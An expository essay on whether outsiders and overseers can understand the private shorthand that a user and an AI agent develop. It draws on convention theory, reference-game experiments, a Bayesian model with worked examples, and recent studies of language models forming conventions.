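# Whether outsiders can read the shorthand an AI agent develops with one user

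## What a private convention is and who else may need to read it

People who work together for a long time settle on short names for recurring jobs and problems, and a newcomer has to ask what many of them mean. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can also pick up such names if it keeps notes from one conversation to the next. A *private convention*, or *shorthand*, is a word, phrase or symbol whose meaning depends on the shared history of one user and one agent.

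In an invented example, Dana runs a small design studio and has used the same assistant since January. One morning in May she types "do the Tuesday thing, but gentle". The assistant goes through the unpaid invoices, writes to four clients and leaves two others alone, as she wanted. In January she had told it to chase any client more than fourteen days late every Tuesday and to mention the late fee. In March a client took offence, and after some discussion Dana and the assistant agreed on a milder version that left out the fee and skipped anyone who had asked for more time. She once called that version "gentle", and that became its name.

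From the six words alone, Dana's business partner would gather that something happens weekly and that Dana wants it softer than usual. The words don't mention invoices, and nobody would guess from "gentle" that two clients get no letter.

None of this is secret, since Dana would explain it to anyone who asked. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026), a design paper on the symbols that a user and an AI companion come to share, also uses "private" to mean specific to the partners, not hidden or encrypted. Codes that people devise to keep others out are a different problem, although a reader who has only the message may not be able to tell whether it is in such a code or in a private convention.

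### Legible and auditable

A message is *legible* if a reader without the shared history can work out its meaning from the text. It is *auditable* if an overseer (a person, organisation or program whose job is to check what an agent does) can use the available records to establish what the message meant and what the agent did because of it.

A message can have either property without the other. If Dana had typed her request out in full, with the fourteen days, the missing fee and the exception for people who need more time, anyone could have read it. But if the assistant had kept no copy of the emails it sent or of that morning's client list, an overseer who wanted to know in August why a particular client got a reminder would have no way to find out. Suppose instead that Dana sent the original six words and the assistant kept the January instruction, the March exchange, the list and the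 four emails. The partner at Dana's shoulder still couldn't understand the message, but an overseer could work out in an hour what it meant and whether the assistant followed it.

Ueno's proposal covers part of what such an overseer would need. For each shared symbol, it would record who proposed the meaning, whether the other side adopted it, and how the two later repaired, reused or dropped it, with pointers to the turns of conversation where these things happened. A label would classify the meaning's origin, for instance as grounded in evidence, written by the user, or inferred by the model and unconfirmed. The last label is needed because a language model can produce a plausible account of where an expression came from even when the account is false. The record covers only what the symbol means, so an auditor would need a separate log of the emails. Ueno would also let users delete a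 symbol's origin while keeping its current meaning, which helps privacy but leaves an overseer with a definition that nobody can trace. So far this is a design with a small prototype, which stores only the latest symbol and its timestamps, without the meaning.

### Why shorthand is useful

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain brevity by what they call least collaborative effort. People in conversation try to limit the work they do between them, from the moment one starts to say something until both accept that the other has understood. A speaker will often offer a clumsy phrase and let the listener help mend it, because that takes the pair less effort than a perfect sentence would take the speaker alone. Dana took several messages in March to settle what "gentle" meant, and has saved a paragraph of instructions each time she has used the word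 since.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give a more everyday example. If you arrange to meet a guest who has never been to your workplace, you have to name the building and the floor as well as the patio. The next time, "on the patio" is enough. When the researchers train models to communicate this way, they compare several candidate descriptions and prefer the one that uses the fewest words and still leads the listener to pick the right item. The only listener they consider is the partner, so whether a third person could follow the message doesn't affect its score. In ordinary life, it seldom matters much to the speaker either.

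Shorthand can also convey things that a full instruction tends to leave out. Ueno imagines a raccoon emoji that an AI companion first uses after an absurd, unavoidable mishap. Months later, the emoji alone can convey what would be longer and probably worse written out: that nobody could have prevented the situation, that the speaker is mildly resigned, that no one is to blame, and that the two of them have been through something similar before.

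### Convention, common ground and pacts

David Lewis published the standard philosophical analysis of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. The analysis starts from coordination problems. Two people want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, and neither minds which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they do not. Nothing about the restaurants settles the choice, but if the two have always gone to Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again because the other will.

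For Lewis, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a recurrent situation S is a convention when five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided at least all but one do.
5. There is some alternative R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

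These facts must also be common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In short, a convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it.

In the example, P has two members, and R is the practice of using "the Tuesday thing" for chasing invoices. "The nagging" would have worked just as well. That is the fifth condition, and it causes difficulty for outsiders because a reader cannot reason from the words back to the job if other words would have served equally. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and the example supports them. "Gentle" at least hints at its meaning, whereas "the Tuesday thing" gives only a day of the week. *Opacity* is the distance between what an expression means to the pair and what its ordinary meaning would suggest.

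Read strictly, the definition fits a piece of software only if the assistant has preferences and shares common knowledge with Dana, and both are open to doubt. But critics have found the definition too demanding for people as well. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticize the common-knowledge condition. Tyler Burge argues that an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language would still be following conventions. For the question of who can read the shorthand, a convention can be defined more loosely as a stable pairing of words and actions that could have been different and that works because both sides keep to it.

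Both parties rely on *common ground* when they use such a pairing. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines this as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. People draw on it whenever they talk. Even "She did it", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, makes little sense until the parties have settled who she is and what she did. Clark separates communal common ground, which people have because they belong to the same community, from personal common ground, which comes from experiences they have had together. A patient may not understand doctors' talk of a "myocardial infarction", but any other doctor can translate it. A private convention rests on personal common ground, so only people who were there or have a record of what happened can translate "the Tuesday thing".

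Clark doubts that chatbots can establish much personal common ground, since they have no childhood, home town or other biography to draw on. This doubt applies less to an assistant that keeps a record of its sessions with one user, because personal common ground normally grows from past conversations with a particular person. But the assistant and the user may still interpret that record differently.

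People misjudge what they share with each other. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground* of *Using Language*, imagines looking at a shell on a beach with his son. He thinks they both take it for a snail shell, while his son thinks they both take it for a conch, and neither notices the mismatch until the father later mentions "the snail shell". Each had acted on his own belief about what they shared. Similarly, the assistant might have taken "gentle" to mean "leave out the late fee" and missed the part about clients who need more time. An overseer would then need to recover both the meaning Dana intended and the one the assistant acted on.

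Partners catch most such slips by *grounding*, in which one says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe the understanding is good enough for current purposes. When partners ground a description of an object and then stick to it, psychologists call the result a *conceptual pact*, a temporary, revisable agreement about how the two of them will describe the object. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, call the same thing an "ad hoc convention" to emphasize its similarity to the lasting, community-wide conventions that Lewis had in mind.

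### The reference game

Psychologists study pacts mainly with one procedure, the repeated *reference game*. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), pairs of students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same twelve cards showing tangrams, abstract black figures made of seven simple shapes. The *describer* (the paper's word is "director") had the cards in a target order, and the *matcher* had them in a random one. The describer described the cards in order, and the matcher rearranged the other set to match. The two could talk as much as they liked. Then the experimenters shuffled both sets and the pair began again, for six rounds in all.

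Descriptions get shorter over the rounds. One describer's first description was of someone ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. By the fourth round it had become "the ice skater", and it stayed that way.

Later versions often run on a screen. Vaduguru and colleagues define a trial as a triple (c, u, l), where c is the target image, u the description and l the image the listener picks. The pair succeeds when l = c. Both players see the whole set of images C and the sequence T of earlier trials. A *naive matcher* reads a pair's descriptions afterwards and tries to pick the same items. The matcher sees C and u but not T, and the share of correct picks is a measure of how legible the descriptions are.

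The game simplifies Dana's case in at least two ways. The players only have to name a picture, while Dana's shorthand names a procedure with exceptions. The experimenter also always knows which picture was right, whereas an overseer investigating what "gentle" meant has no known answer to check against.

### Where an agent holds what it has learned

A language model computes its output from its weights, which are numbers set by training, and the text it receives. The *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. Within a single long conversation, shorthand can stay in this window, because the exchange that gave "gentle" its meaning is still part of the input. Vaduguru and colleagues train their models to adapt this way, so the weights don't change during a game.

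Once the conversation ends, that text is gone from the model's input unless some other part of the system saves it. A *memory store* is text or data about a user that the system keeps outside the model and supplies to it in later conversations. Depending on the product, it might hold whole transcripts or a one-line note. The alternative is to change the weights. Developers can leave the general model, the *base model*, untouched and add an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for one task or one user. A person can open and correct a note that reads "gentle = no late fee, skip clients who asked for more time". An adapter trained on Dana's conversations might produce the same four emails, but it would contain no text for a person to read.

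### Three outside readers

An *outside reader* is anyone who took no part in forming the convention. For Dana's message there are three to think about.

Another user, such as the business partner who covers for her in August, usually has only the message. An overseer may also have the history, if someone kept the logs and the overseer has permission to read them; otherwise the overseer has only the message too. The third reader is a later version of the model. When the company behind the assistant replaces the model, the new version has different weights but inherits whatever the memory store contains. It may matter most that this version interprets "gentle" correctly, since it will be sending the emails.

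*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports an experiment that separated several of these positions. A describer played six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second, who had spent the first six in one of four situations. Some second matchers sat beside the describer as silent participants. Some watched and heard everything on a monitor in the next room. Others were in the same room and could hear the talk but not see the figures, and the rest were elsewhere, doing an unrelated task. An overseer with complete logs is roughly in the position of the person at the monitor. An overseer who has the chat but not the files and emails it refers to is more like the listener who could not see the figures, and the business partner is like the one who was elsewhere. The new model has no counterpart in the experiment, because it was not present in any form and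 works from notes.

All of those second matchers could stop the describer once their turn came and ask what a phrase meant. The business partner can call Dana, and the new model can ask her a question before it sends anything. But an overseer reading old logs of other people's conversations often has nobody to ask.

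## How a shared history changes what words mean

A reader with nobody to ask must rely on what words usually mean. How well that works depends on how far the pair has moved from those meanings. One can calculate this using CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), a model by Hawkins and colleagues that treats conversation as a problem of guessing what a particular partner takes each word to mean.

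### Beliefs at two levels

The model describes an agent, human or artificial, with beliefs at two levels. The upper level, Θ, represents how people in general use each word. The lower level contains a separate lexicon φₖ for each partner k, which assigns a meaning to every word. The agent assumes each partner's lexicon is drawn from the general pattern, so it expects a stranger to talk roughly as most people do. It can be more certain about some words than others.

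In a reference game the describer has a target figure o and must choose an utterance u. The model starts from an imagined literal matcher, who looks u up in a lexicon φ and picks a figure it applies to. L₀(o | u, φ) is the probability that this matcher picks o. The value of the utterance is then

U(u; o, φ) = (1 − w) · log L₀(o | u, φ) − w · c(u)

where c(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its number of words, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on brevity. Because of the logarithm, misleading the matcher costs far more than leaving the matcher to guess.

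The describer can't see the partner's lexicon and so averages over all the possible ones, each weighted by its probability P(φₖ). This is the speaker rule:

S(u | o) ∝ exp{ α · Σ P(φₖ) · U(u; o, φₖ) }

The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1, and α sets how decisively the describer goes for the best option. At α = 0 the choice is random. The matcher reasons backwards from the utterance, by the listener rule:

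L(o | u) ∝ exp{ α · Σ P(φₖ) · log S₁(u | o, φₖ) }

Here S₁(u | o, φₖ) is the probability that a describer who was certain of the lexicon φₖ would say u for o. It is proportional to exp{α · U(u; o, φₖ)}. The two players can have different values of α.

After each round both players learn which figure was the target and which one the matcher picked. If Dₖ is the record of all rounds with partner k, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief about both levels at once:

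P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

The first factor on the right measures how well a lexicon explains what the partner did. The other two pull the agent back towards ordinary usage. (Engineers can create a similar pull in an adapting language model by adding a penalty during training.) Summing the result over Θ gives the agent's expectations for this partner, and summing over the partners' lexicons gives its new beliefs about people in general.

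### Two figures and two words

In a simple example, the words "heron" and "kettle" each name one of two figures, A or B. There are four possible lexicons: "heron" for A and "kettle" for B, the reverse, both words for A, and both for B. If ordinary usage doesn't favor any of them, each lexicon starts with probability 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set α = 1 and w = 0 and assume the literal matcher errs 1% of the time.

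In the first round the describer calls A "heron". A describer with the first lexicon would do that with probability 0.99, and one with the reverse lexicon with probability 0.01. In the other two lexicons both words name the same figure, so neither word is a better choice and the probability is 0.5. Multiplying each starting value by these numbers gives 0.2475, 0.0025, 0.125 and 0.125. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the four lexicons probabilities of 0.495, 0.005, 0.25 and 0.25. A round in which the describer calls B "kettle" has the same effect. The probability of the pair's own lexicon reaches 0.88 after four rounds and 0.99 after eight.

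Under the listener rule, these beliefs lead the matcher who hears "heron" to pick A 50% of the time before the first round, 90% after one round and 99% after eight. An outside reader who has only the population prior still holds the four equal values, so the reader succeeds 50% of the time, however much the pair practices.

Ordinary usage usually does lean one way. Let p be the chance that someone in the general population uses each word as the pair does. The same calculation then gives these success rates:

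| p | Outside reader | Partner after 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 52% | 69% | 89% | 99% |

Outsiders can still read shorthand that stays close to ordinary usage. But a pair with enough shared history can also successfully use words in ways that run against their ordinary meaning, and an outside reader then gets them wrong almost every time. The partner in the bottom row would usually miss the first round too, but learns from the revealed answer. By the eighth round, the three pairs are equally successful. An overseer who sees only that an assistant keeps doing what its user wants therefore can't tell whether anyone else could read the instructions.

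A decisive reader can do worse than a hesitant one. If p is 0.45, ordinary usage slightly favors a meaning other than the pair's, and a reader with α = 1 is right 39% of the time. A reader with α = 8, a value that Hawkins and colleagues use in several simulations, is right only 2% of the time, because this reader nearly always chooses the meaning that ordinary usage favors.

### How pairs get that far

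By the speaker rule, the describer in the bottom row would open with "heron" for A only about once in forty tries. A pair could get there by starting with longer descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues simulated describers who could combine two words, each with a 55% chance of meaning the target to the partner. One word alone would point to the wrong figure 45% of the time. Two words would both point to it only about 20% of the time, and when they contradict each other, the matcher has to guess. The second word is worth including at first, but after a few successes it adds almost nothing, and the average description shrinks from about 1.5 words to one.

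Human pairs do much the same. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) analyses 83 pairs and finds that 57% of the words in their final descriptions had already appeared in their first ones. For example, a "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" could become "choir singer". Different pairs kept different parts, so their descriptions grew steadily less alike. Most of this shorthand is therefore left over from a description that a stranger might have followed, which is a milder change than the one in the bottom row of the table. But some labels came later, such as "portrait", which one pair first used for a figure in the third round.

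A pair's shared history also affects how much a word covers. In another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, 127 pairs gave meanings to made-up words such as "niwa". Some pairs constantly had to tell apart objects that differed only in a fine detail, such as two shades of blue, and others never did. Afterwards, people who never had to make these distinctions reported an average of 2.3 words that covered two objects, compared with 0.04 for those who constantly did. Someone who found "niwa" next to one blue square in a log could not tell whether it also applied to the other shade.

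A shared history can also change how a pair describes things they have never discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had 302 people describe some tangrams alone, play a reference game with different tangrams, and then describe the original ones again. Partners' descriptions of the original tangrams became more alike, by 0.03 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The change was small, but it suggests that a glossary of past uses would miss part of what a pair has come to share.

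### From one partner to people in general

The upper level of the model learns more slowly, because each partner is only one example of how people talk. Suppose the agent starts with an even guess about the share of people who use "heron" for A. If N partners have all clearly used it that way, the new estimate is

(λ/2 + N) / (λ + N)

where λ is how firmly the agent held its first guess. With λ = 2, the value in the simulations of Hawkins and colleagues, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.67 after one partner, 0.75 after two and 0.8 after three. It doesn't matter how long each of them talked, once their usage is clear. A year with Dana moves the estimate no further than 0.67, while three users who each spend an afternoon with the agent can bring it to 0.8. If the agent was surer to begin with, say λ = 20, one partner moves it only to 0.52.

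A private usage that someone learns from several partners can become part of that person's general vocabulary, but not the vocabulary of people who never met those partners. An assistant with many users could similarly learn an expression from several of them and use it with another who has never seen it.

Hawkins and colleagues compare this arrangement with two simpler ones. An agent could keep a single lexicon and update it after every conversation, but it would then use Dana's shorthand with strangers. Or it could keep a separate lexicon for each partner, but it would then start from nothing with each new one. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier version of the model to simulate a matcher whose partners all used a word in the same way. When the matcher met its second partner, its expectations fell back almost to where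 they had started. By the fourth partner, it was right on the first try about 75% of the time, compared with 50% with the first partner.

### What speakers do with a new partner

People also return to longer descriptions when their partner changes. In the experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, describers went from 8.2 words per figure to 30.4 when a matcher who had been elsewhere for the first six rounds took over. They had used 40.7 at the start, so practice had helped a little. The transcripts contain no sign of describers offering the new matcher the old label for future use, with a phrase such as "let's call this one stair climber".

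Describers used 15.4 words with matchers who had sat beside them all along and 22.6 with matchers who had watched on the monitor, though both groups had seen and heard the same things. The model can't account for this difference because Dₖ contains only rounds played with partner k, not rounds that k watched. Matchers who had heard everything but seen no figures got the longest descriptions, at 45.5 words.

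These describers made their language more explicit as soon as they knew their audience had changed. Nothing tells Dana that her audience has changed when an overseer opens her messages three months later.

Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Everyone played sixteen rounds with each of the other three members, always with the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when partners changed, but the opening description became shorter from one partner to the next. The 2020 paper reports that, in the same experiment, matchers' accuracy dropped when partners changed, but their initial accuracy with each new partner improved as they met more of their group. Pairs who were not playing together also came to use more of the same words.

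Practice at describing tangrams could explain the shorter openings and fewer mistakes without any belief about what the community shares. Hawkins and colleagues argue that practice alone would not have led each group to converge on its own descriptions, as it did. This convergence is good evidence that labels spread within groups, but it doesn't show how much of the shortening came from practice. Hawkins and colleagues suggest further experiments to separate the two.

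### Group boundaries

Teams, professions and families fall between a single partner and the whole population. *Respect the code* (Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer to the model for such groups, so that a partner's lexicon comes from a group's pattern and the group's pattern from the population's. A convention formed inside a group should then extend at first to its new members but not to outsiders. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a related process, in which a listener starts with a stereotype of the speaker's population and revises it as messages come in.

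An experiment tested this with 132 people in 33 groups of four. The experimenters assigned each group at random to a red or a blue team, which participants could see only from the colour of the avatars. Everyone played with the three others in their group in turn, then wrote descriptions of the same tangrams for a new member of their own team and for a new member of the other team. These descriptions averaged 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other. During the game, participants' first descriptions for each partner had averaged 9.4 words for the first partner, 8.3 for the second and 7.3 for the third. The descriptions for the other team also used more of the words from early in the game.

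The second experiment tested whether the extra words helped. The researchers recruited 500 people who had not played and showed them the descriptions, each with four figures to choose from. Readers did slightly better with descriptions meant for the other team, but only when the writer had written those first, and even then the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.044). Some short labels are clear, so a description's length is a poor measure of how easy it is to understand.

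The difference is only one word, but the teams meant almost nothing to people. It is still striking that writers wrote less for a newcomer from their own team, who hadn't played any of the games either. Dana might likewise assume that her business partner needs less explanation.

### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes perfect memory of every round. Hawkins and colleagues usually add forgetting by multiplying a round's weight by a factor β, often 0.8, each time another round passes. The weights then add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which never exceeds 5, so even an endless history counts for no more than five fresh rounds. The partner in the bottom row of the table would level off at about 95%. Some forgetting is useful, because without it early misunderstandings linger. But this decay doesn't separate short-term from long-term memory, and it poorly describes a note that an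 assistant stores unchanged for a year.

The game also reveals the right answer after every round, whereas Dana's assistant may never find out that it misread an instruction. In that case, Dana and the assistant go on learning from different evidence. The exact calculation also becomes unmanageable as the number of possible words and meanings grows. Finally, the model describes people and may not apply to AI agents. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) finds that agents built on language models that handle images can succeed at reference games by using long geometric descriptions, and that the wording of agents that played together is no more alike than that of agents paired only for the analysis.

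The formulas score an utterance only by how well the partner understands it and how much effort the words take, so they don't account for deliberate concealment. Modeling a describer who wanted to exclude outsiders would require another term that lowers an utterance's score when they can understand it. That describer might well choose the same word as one who was only being brief.

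## Whether people and language models form shorthand together

In CHAI's speaker rule, descriptions get shorter because every word carries a penalty, which for people reflects the time and effort of talking. A language model has no comparable reason to be brief unless its training or instructions supply one, so it may not shorten its descriptions as people do. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by having people and models play the same reference games.

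### Tangrams with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared three kinds of pair: two people, a person and GPT-5 (an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text), and two copies of GPT-5. Each pair worked with the same ten tangrams for 50 turns, with every figure appearing once in each of five blocks. The partners swapped roles after each turn and got feedback on every guess. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus formatting notes. The researchers kept data from 109 people. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a program, though 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed it was an AI.

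The researchers measured how much of its wording a pair reused by comparing each description with the previous one of the same figure. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | down to about 30 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
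| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |

The overlap score falls when a pair shortens its descriptions, even if the remaining words are the same. A pair that cuts a twenty-word description to six of its original words scores 0.3, while a pair that repeats all twenty scores 1. The high overlap between copies of GPT-5 therefore mostly reflects repetition. Some of it may not depend on the partner, since *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* found equally high overlap between agents from different pairs. Jones and colleagues did not compare agents from different pairs.

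The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the copies learned something from each other. The matcher picked the wrong figure 44% of the time in the first block and almost never by the fourth, although the descriptions were about as long as before. The two copies had come to agree on which description went with which figure. The descriptions were therefore conventions in the loose sense, but at 56 words they were too long to call shorthand.

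Mixed pairs, made up of a person and GPT-5, did worst. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions between people but only 5% between copies of GPT-5, which tended to list triangles and angles instead. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name and GPT-5 didn't use it. Describers tended to keep more of a description that had just worked than of one that had failed, except when GPT-5 was describing to a person. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

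A second experiment tested whether style alone caused the trouble. The researchers added instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. With this human-like prompt, GPT-5 might first describe a figure by its diamond head, raised arm and skinny leg, and eventually call it "leaping dancer". The experiment included 39 mixed pairs with the new prompt, 39 with the old one and 32 human pairs.

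The mixed pairs' descriptions became as short as the human pairs'. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the old prompt (p = 0.04), but word overlap did not reliably improve, and the mixed pairs remained well behind the human pairs on both measures. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures as well as a similar style. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers had refined the prompt on games between copies of GPT-5, and a prompt refined on games with people might have closed more of the gap.

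An assistant can therefore send a user clipped messages that look like shorthand but that the user does not reliably understand. An overseer reading them in a log could not conclude from their brevity that the user and the assistant understood each other.

### Why a similar study found falling accuracy

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a later model, GPT-5.2, and pictures of baskets. One partner described twelve baskets in order, and the other arranged a set to match. They kept these roles for all four rounds and could chat freely. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, much as in the tangram game. But the accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92% to 77%, whereas the copies of GPT-5 had risen to 99%.

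The roles were fixed, so the study also gives separate results for pairs in which the model described and pairs in which the person did. The tangram game's averages for mixed pairs combine the two. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or described the baskets in the wrong order. When a person described baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and didn't improve, and these pairs used the most words and turns.

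The two studies disagree more about accuracy than about length. In both, the models stayed wordy when they weren't told to shorten their messages. Models from other companies behave similarly. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) ran 150 games between copies of three commercial models. All three models differed from human pairs on at least three of four measures of how partners build understanding.

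Members of both teams then collaborated on a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). It used baskets, fixed roles and five rounds, with 40 games between copies of either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. Half the games used a prompt that called for concise but informative messages. In the other half, the prompt required one or two words in later rounds, and the describer was also told that its partner was waiting and that each character took half a second to send.

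With the mild prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the game. The forceful prompt cut them by 63% and 76%. GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the fifth, reused its earlier wording completely and still reached 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 also became brief, but its accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. Some labels, such as "dark round basket", had become too vague to identify one basket among many.

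The follow-up attributes the conflict between the earlier studies to prompting. This explanation is convincing for length, although the two prompts also differed in format and in their rules for conversation. Neither prompting nor fixed roles can explain the falling accuracy, because the follow-up also had fixed roles and its accuracy was high with both prompts.

Memory is a more likely cause. In the original basket study, the model had each round's pictures only during that round, so in later rounds it had the old descriptions but not the pictures they referred to. The follow-up kept the earlier pictures in the context window, as the tangram study had done, but it did not test this change separately, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, an assistant could have the same problem when its notes keep a user's phrase but not the thing the phrase referred to.

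The original basket study also slightly supports the idea that partners do better when they are alike. When GPT-5.2 played with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50% whichever model gave the descriptions. But the researchers ran each of these pairings only once or twice.

### Training models to be brief

Developers can also train models to be brief. Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, using simulated games in which one model described a picture and another guessed the picture. They compared their rule, favoring the shortest description that works, with two simpler rules.

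Suppose the describer produces four candidate descriptions of 5, 8, 12 and 20 words, and only the five-word one fails. The three rules rank them differently:

- **Success alone** prefers each of the three working descriptions to the failed one, but has no preference between 8 words and 20.
- **Cost alone** prefers the five-word description to all the others, although it fails.
- **Success and cost together** prefer the eight-word description to the other three.

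The combined rule never compares a description with those from earlier turns. A two-word label usually loses on the first turn because the listener can't tell what it means. After several turns the listener may understand the same label, and it then wins over any longer description. The rule therefore rewards the model for using shorthand that the shared history has made understandable.

The researchers then had people play as listeners, in games with four pictures and five rounds. With photographs, the model trained on the combined rule shortened its descriptions by 41% over the game, while listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to the ones that didn't adapt. Training for success alone made descriptions 7% longer over the game. When the researchers trained for brevity alone,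 they tested the result only with a model as listener, and that listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

These results look much better than those of the mixed pairs in the tangram study, but the task was easier in two ways. There were four pictures to choose from instead of ten, and the model always gave the descriptions, so only the person had to learn a partner's names for things. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a model's shorthand, but not whether the two can develop one together. Vaduguru and colleagues call the conventions "legible to human listeners", but these listeners had played from the first turn, so they were not outsiders.

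Models can also learn brevity from examples, without an explicit penalty for length. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a speaker mentions something again in fewer words, as when "the Seattle Christmas parade" becomes "the parade". They trained two open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to prefer the full form for first mentions and the short form for repeated ones. Without the training on first mentions, a model might use shortened names before the listener can understand them.

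The first of the two benchmarks used to test the models is a reference game played only in words. The model being tested describes one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guesses which object it is. Each object comes up six times. The trained Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Neither the untrained versions nor GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more efficient, and their messages often grew longer.

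People got down to 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. In the study by Vaduguru and colleagues, 9 of 30 human describers in the photograph games also stayed wordy and kept introducing new words. The human standard in these comparisons therefore partly reflects the selection of people who behaved as the theory predicts.

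The second benchmark is closer to an assistant's ordinary work. It contains 481 exchanges in which someone asks about a public-service topic, such as motor-vehicle rules, and the model must complete the reply. GPT-4o judged which of two replies referred more concisely to things already mentioned. The trained Gemma won 121 comparisons against the original's 45, and the trained Llama won 135 against 46. Most of the rest were ties. This shows that the habit of referring concisely carries over from television dialogue to customer questions. But each test covers a single reply that nobody had to act on, so the benchmark measures brevity and not whether a user would have understood.

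Hua and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour by prompting. A general request not to waste words had little effect. When they told the models to shorten their messages every round, three of the four kept switching to new words, which left the listener with no stable terms to learn. Only detailed instructions to reuse words from earlier messages, and then to stop changing them, produced messages that were both short and consistent.

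### From one game to months of use

All of these experiments are short. The basket game took people about an hour on average. No study seems to have followed the shorthand of one person and one assistant over days or weeks. The nearest evidence comes from chat logs and concerns only the user's side. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) find in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that people settle on ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) find in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that users' habits change little over six months.

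The experiments also lag behind model releases. The newest model in any of these games, GPT-5.5, played only with copies of itself, and the newest to play with people was GPT-5.2. A later model might infer from a mild request to be concise what these models had to be told explicitly.

The evidence so far suggests that a model under no pressure to be brief will keep writing full descriptions. This should help outside readers, but long descriptions can still be unclear. In the first block of the tangram game, GPT-5's descriptions ran to 58 words, and another copy of the model still misread almost half of them.

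The model's wordiness also doesn't make the user write more. Dana coined "gentle" herself, and her six words would be just as obscure if the assistant answered in paragraphs. But its answers could explain some of what she meant. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the basket game, the matcher usually repeated the whole description as it placed a basket, where a person would type "got it". An assistant that confirmed Dana's request this way would write that it was leaving off the late fee and skipping two clients, and her business partner could read that in August. If the developer trained the assistant to save words, or Dana got tired of the repetition and told it to be brief, the log might contain only "done".

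## How much of a pair's shorthand outsiders understand

Someone who overhears a conversation can catch every word and still understand less than the person the speaker is addressing. Schober and Clark showed this in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989) by adding a third person to the tangram game. A describer and a matcher talked as usual, while the third person listened in silence and tried to arrange the same figures. The matchers tended to do better than the overhearers, according to Catchpole's doctoral thesis, *Interaction in dialogue* (2006).

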